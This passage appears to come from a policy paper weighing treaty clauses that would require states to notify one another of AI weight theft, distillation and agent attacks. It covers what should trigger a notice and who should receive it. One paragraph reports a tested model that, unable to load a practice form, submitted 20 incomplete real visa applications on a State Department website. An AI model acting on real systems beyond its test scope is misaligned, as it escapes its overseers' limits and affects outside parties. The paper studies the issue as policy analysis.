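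Politics is the other difficulty. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a second link, between the defence ministries, must be arranged 48 hours ahead. If calls on an emergency hotline can go unanswered in a crisis, an angry government will be even quicker to stop giving notice that it has no duty to give.

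Governments volunteer information when it suits them. The distillation advisory was in effect a voluntary notice to the whole world, including the companies it accused. It served the American government's interest in protecting its developers, and it came about two years after the activity it described began. A government whose best company had lost its best model to a rival would gain much less from disclosing the loss. Clause E therefore produces hardly any needless notices, but it is least reliable for the secret copy, which other governments cannot learn about any other way. The record on agent attacks is similar. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the public learned of recent attacks only through independent research, government evaluators, or disclosures by AI firms and the companies their agents had breached.

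### Which gaps better wording can close

| Gap | Clauses | Can better wording close it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Accident" may leave out theft | A | Yes, with "loss of exclusive control, whatever its cause" |
| Nobody has defined "significance" | A | Partly, by presuming it for any model that outranks the best open one |
| Investigators cannot confirm the theft | B | Yes, by requiring notice on specific evidence |
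| The list goes out of date | B, D | Yes, by ranking models instead of naming them |
| The source state takes no emergency measures | C | No |
| The government prefers to keep quiet | E | No |
| No weights leave the developer | A, B, C, D | Only by adding a separate duty |
| Nobody discovers the theft | All | No |

Repairing clauses A and B changes what kind of trigger they are. Once clause A presumes significance for every model above the best open one, the official no longer has to forecast anything, and the clause becomes a list of thefts like clause B. Once clause B accepts specific evidence instead of confirmation, it becomes the first half of clause D. A negotiator who starts from the 1986 text and fixes each fault will probably end up near clause D, which may be easier to accept as a series of amendments than as a new idea.

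No wording of the trigger works if nobody discovers the theft. The remedy is outside audits, which the clause does not cover. *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a treaty that would require information-security audits of developers above a threshold of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits.

Replacing "model weights" with something broader, such as "dangerous AI capabilities", could cover the distillation and agent cases, but it would be a mistake for distillation. Distillation has no moment of release, since each request looks like ordinary use and the developer is selling the answers. European rules make financial firms add up related incidents that share a root cause, so a treaty could in principle count requests from linked accounts. But governments would then have to agree how many answers amount to a leak, and many companies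 train models on other models' outputs to some degree. The drafter should also avoid the word "theft" in the trigger and use "taken a usable copy of the weights", which clearly excludes distillation. OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an entry with automatically generated text in a database of AI incidents, already applies "theft" to distillation, and a government could cite such usage to demand notices that nobody had meant to require.

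The agent attack should have its own notification duty, and an effect-based trigger works much better for it than for leaks. The attacked computer is in a particular country, so the source state can usually tell whom to warn once it knows what the agent did. The lower limit is hard to set. Hoefer recounts that a model Anthropic was testing could not load a practice copy of an American government form, found the real one on a State Department website, and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Had the website belonged to a foreign ministry, a duty to report every unauthorised act by an agent would have required a diplomatic notice about these incomplete applications. After the reaction in Australia, the foreign ministry may not have thought this needless.

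### Who should receive the notice

Clause A lets the source state decide which states are affected, and it may decide that only its allies are. Unless a central body forwards every notice, as the IAEA does, a state that accepts its duty to notify could still leave other affected states uninformed.

Clauses B and D avoid the choice by naming all parties as recipients, but the thief may be one of them. If a rival state has secretly copied the model, it learns from the notice that the developer has found out, and it may hide its traces or use the model sooner. A drafter could let the source state leave out any party it suspects on good evidence, but the suspect would usually still find out. Suppose 130 other parties receive the notice, and each has a 2 percent chance of letting the news reach the suspect. The chance that none does is 0.98¹³⁰, or about 7 percent. If the source state tells only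 five close allies, the chance is about 90 percent, but the other 125 governments get no warning.

The five-ally version is tempting to intelligence services and sometimes justified for a few days, while investigators are still watching the intruder. After that, the developer will normally have cut off the intruder's access, which reveals the discovery anyway, so little reason for secrecy remains. A short, fixed delay for an active investigation seems a better exception than a power to choose recipients. Excluding a suspected state is also harmful if the suspicion is wrong, because the thief might intend to attack that state.

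The health regulations take a middle course, in which a state notifies the World Health Organization, which normally does not tell every other state until certain conditions hold, such as confirmed spread across borders. This delay gives officials time to check a report of an outbreak, but it would help less with leaked weights, because confirming that a file has spread would take far longer than the spread itself.

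There is no good reason to limit who is notified under clause C, since emergency orders to hospitals and power companies soon become public. Decision 87/600 limits notification to the Commission and the affected states. That limit suits fallout, but here it would bring back the problem with clause A.

Clause E leaves the choice entirely to the sender. Karson and Koh want a channel between only the United States and China, because those countries have the strongest models and a small group is easier to coordinate. This is probably right for a malfunctioning agent that one government might mistake for an attack by the other. It is a poor fit for the public post, because the governments that most need a warning have weak defences and no leading developers, and they would be outside the channel. The two governments could agree to pass such notices on to everyone else, which would take little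 effort, but a duty to do so would remove the sender's choice and so would no longer be clause E.
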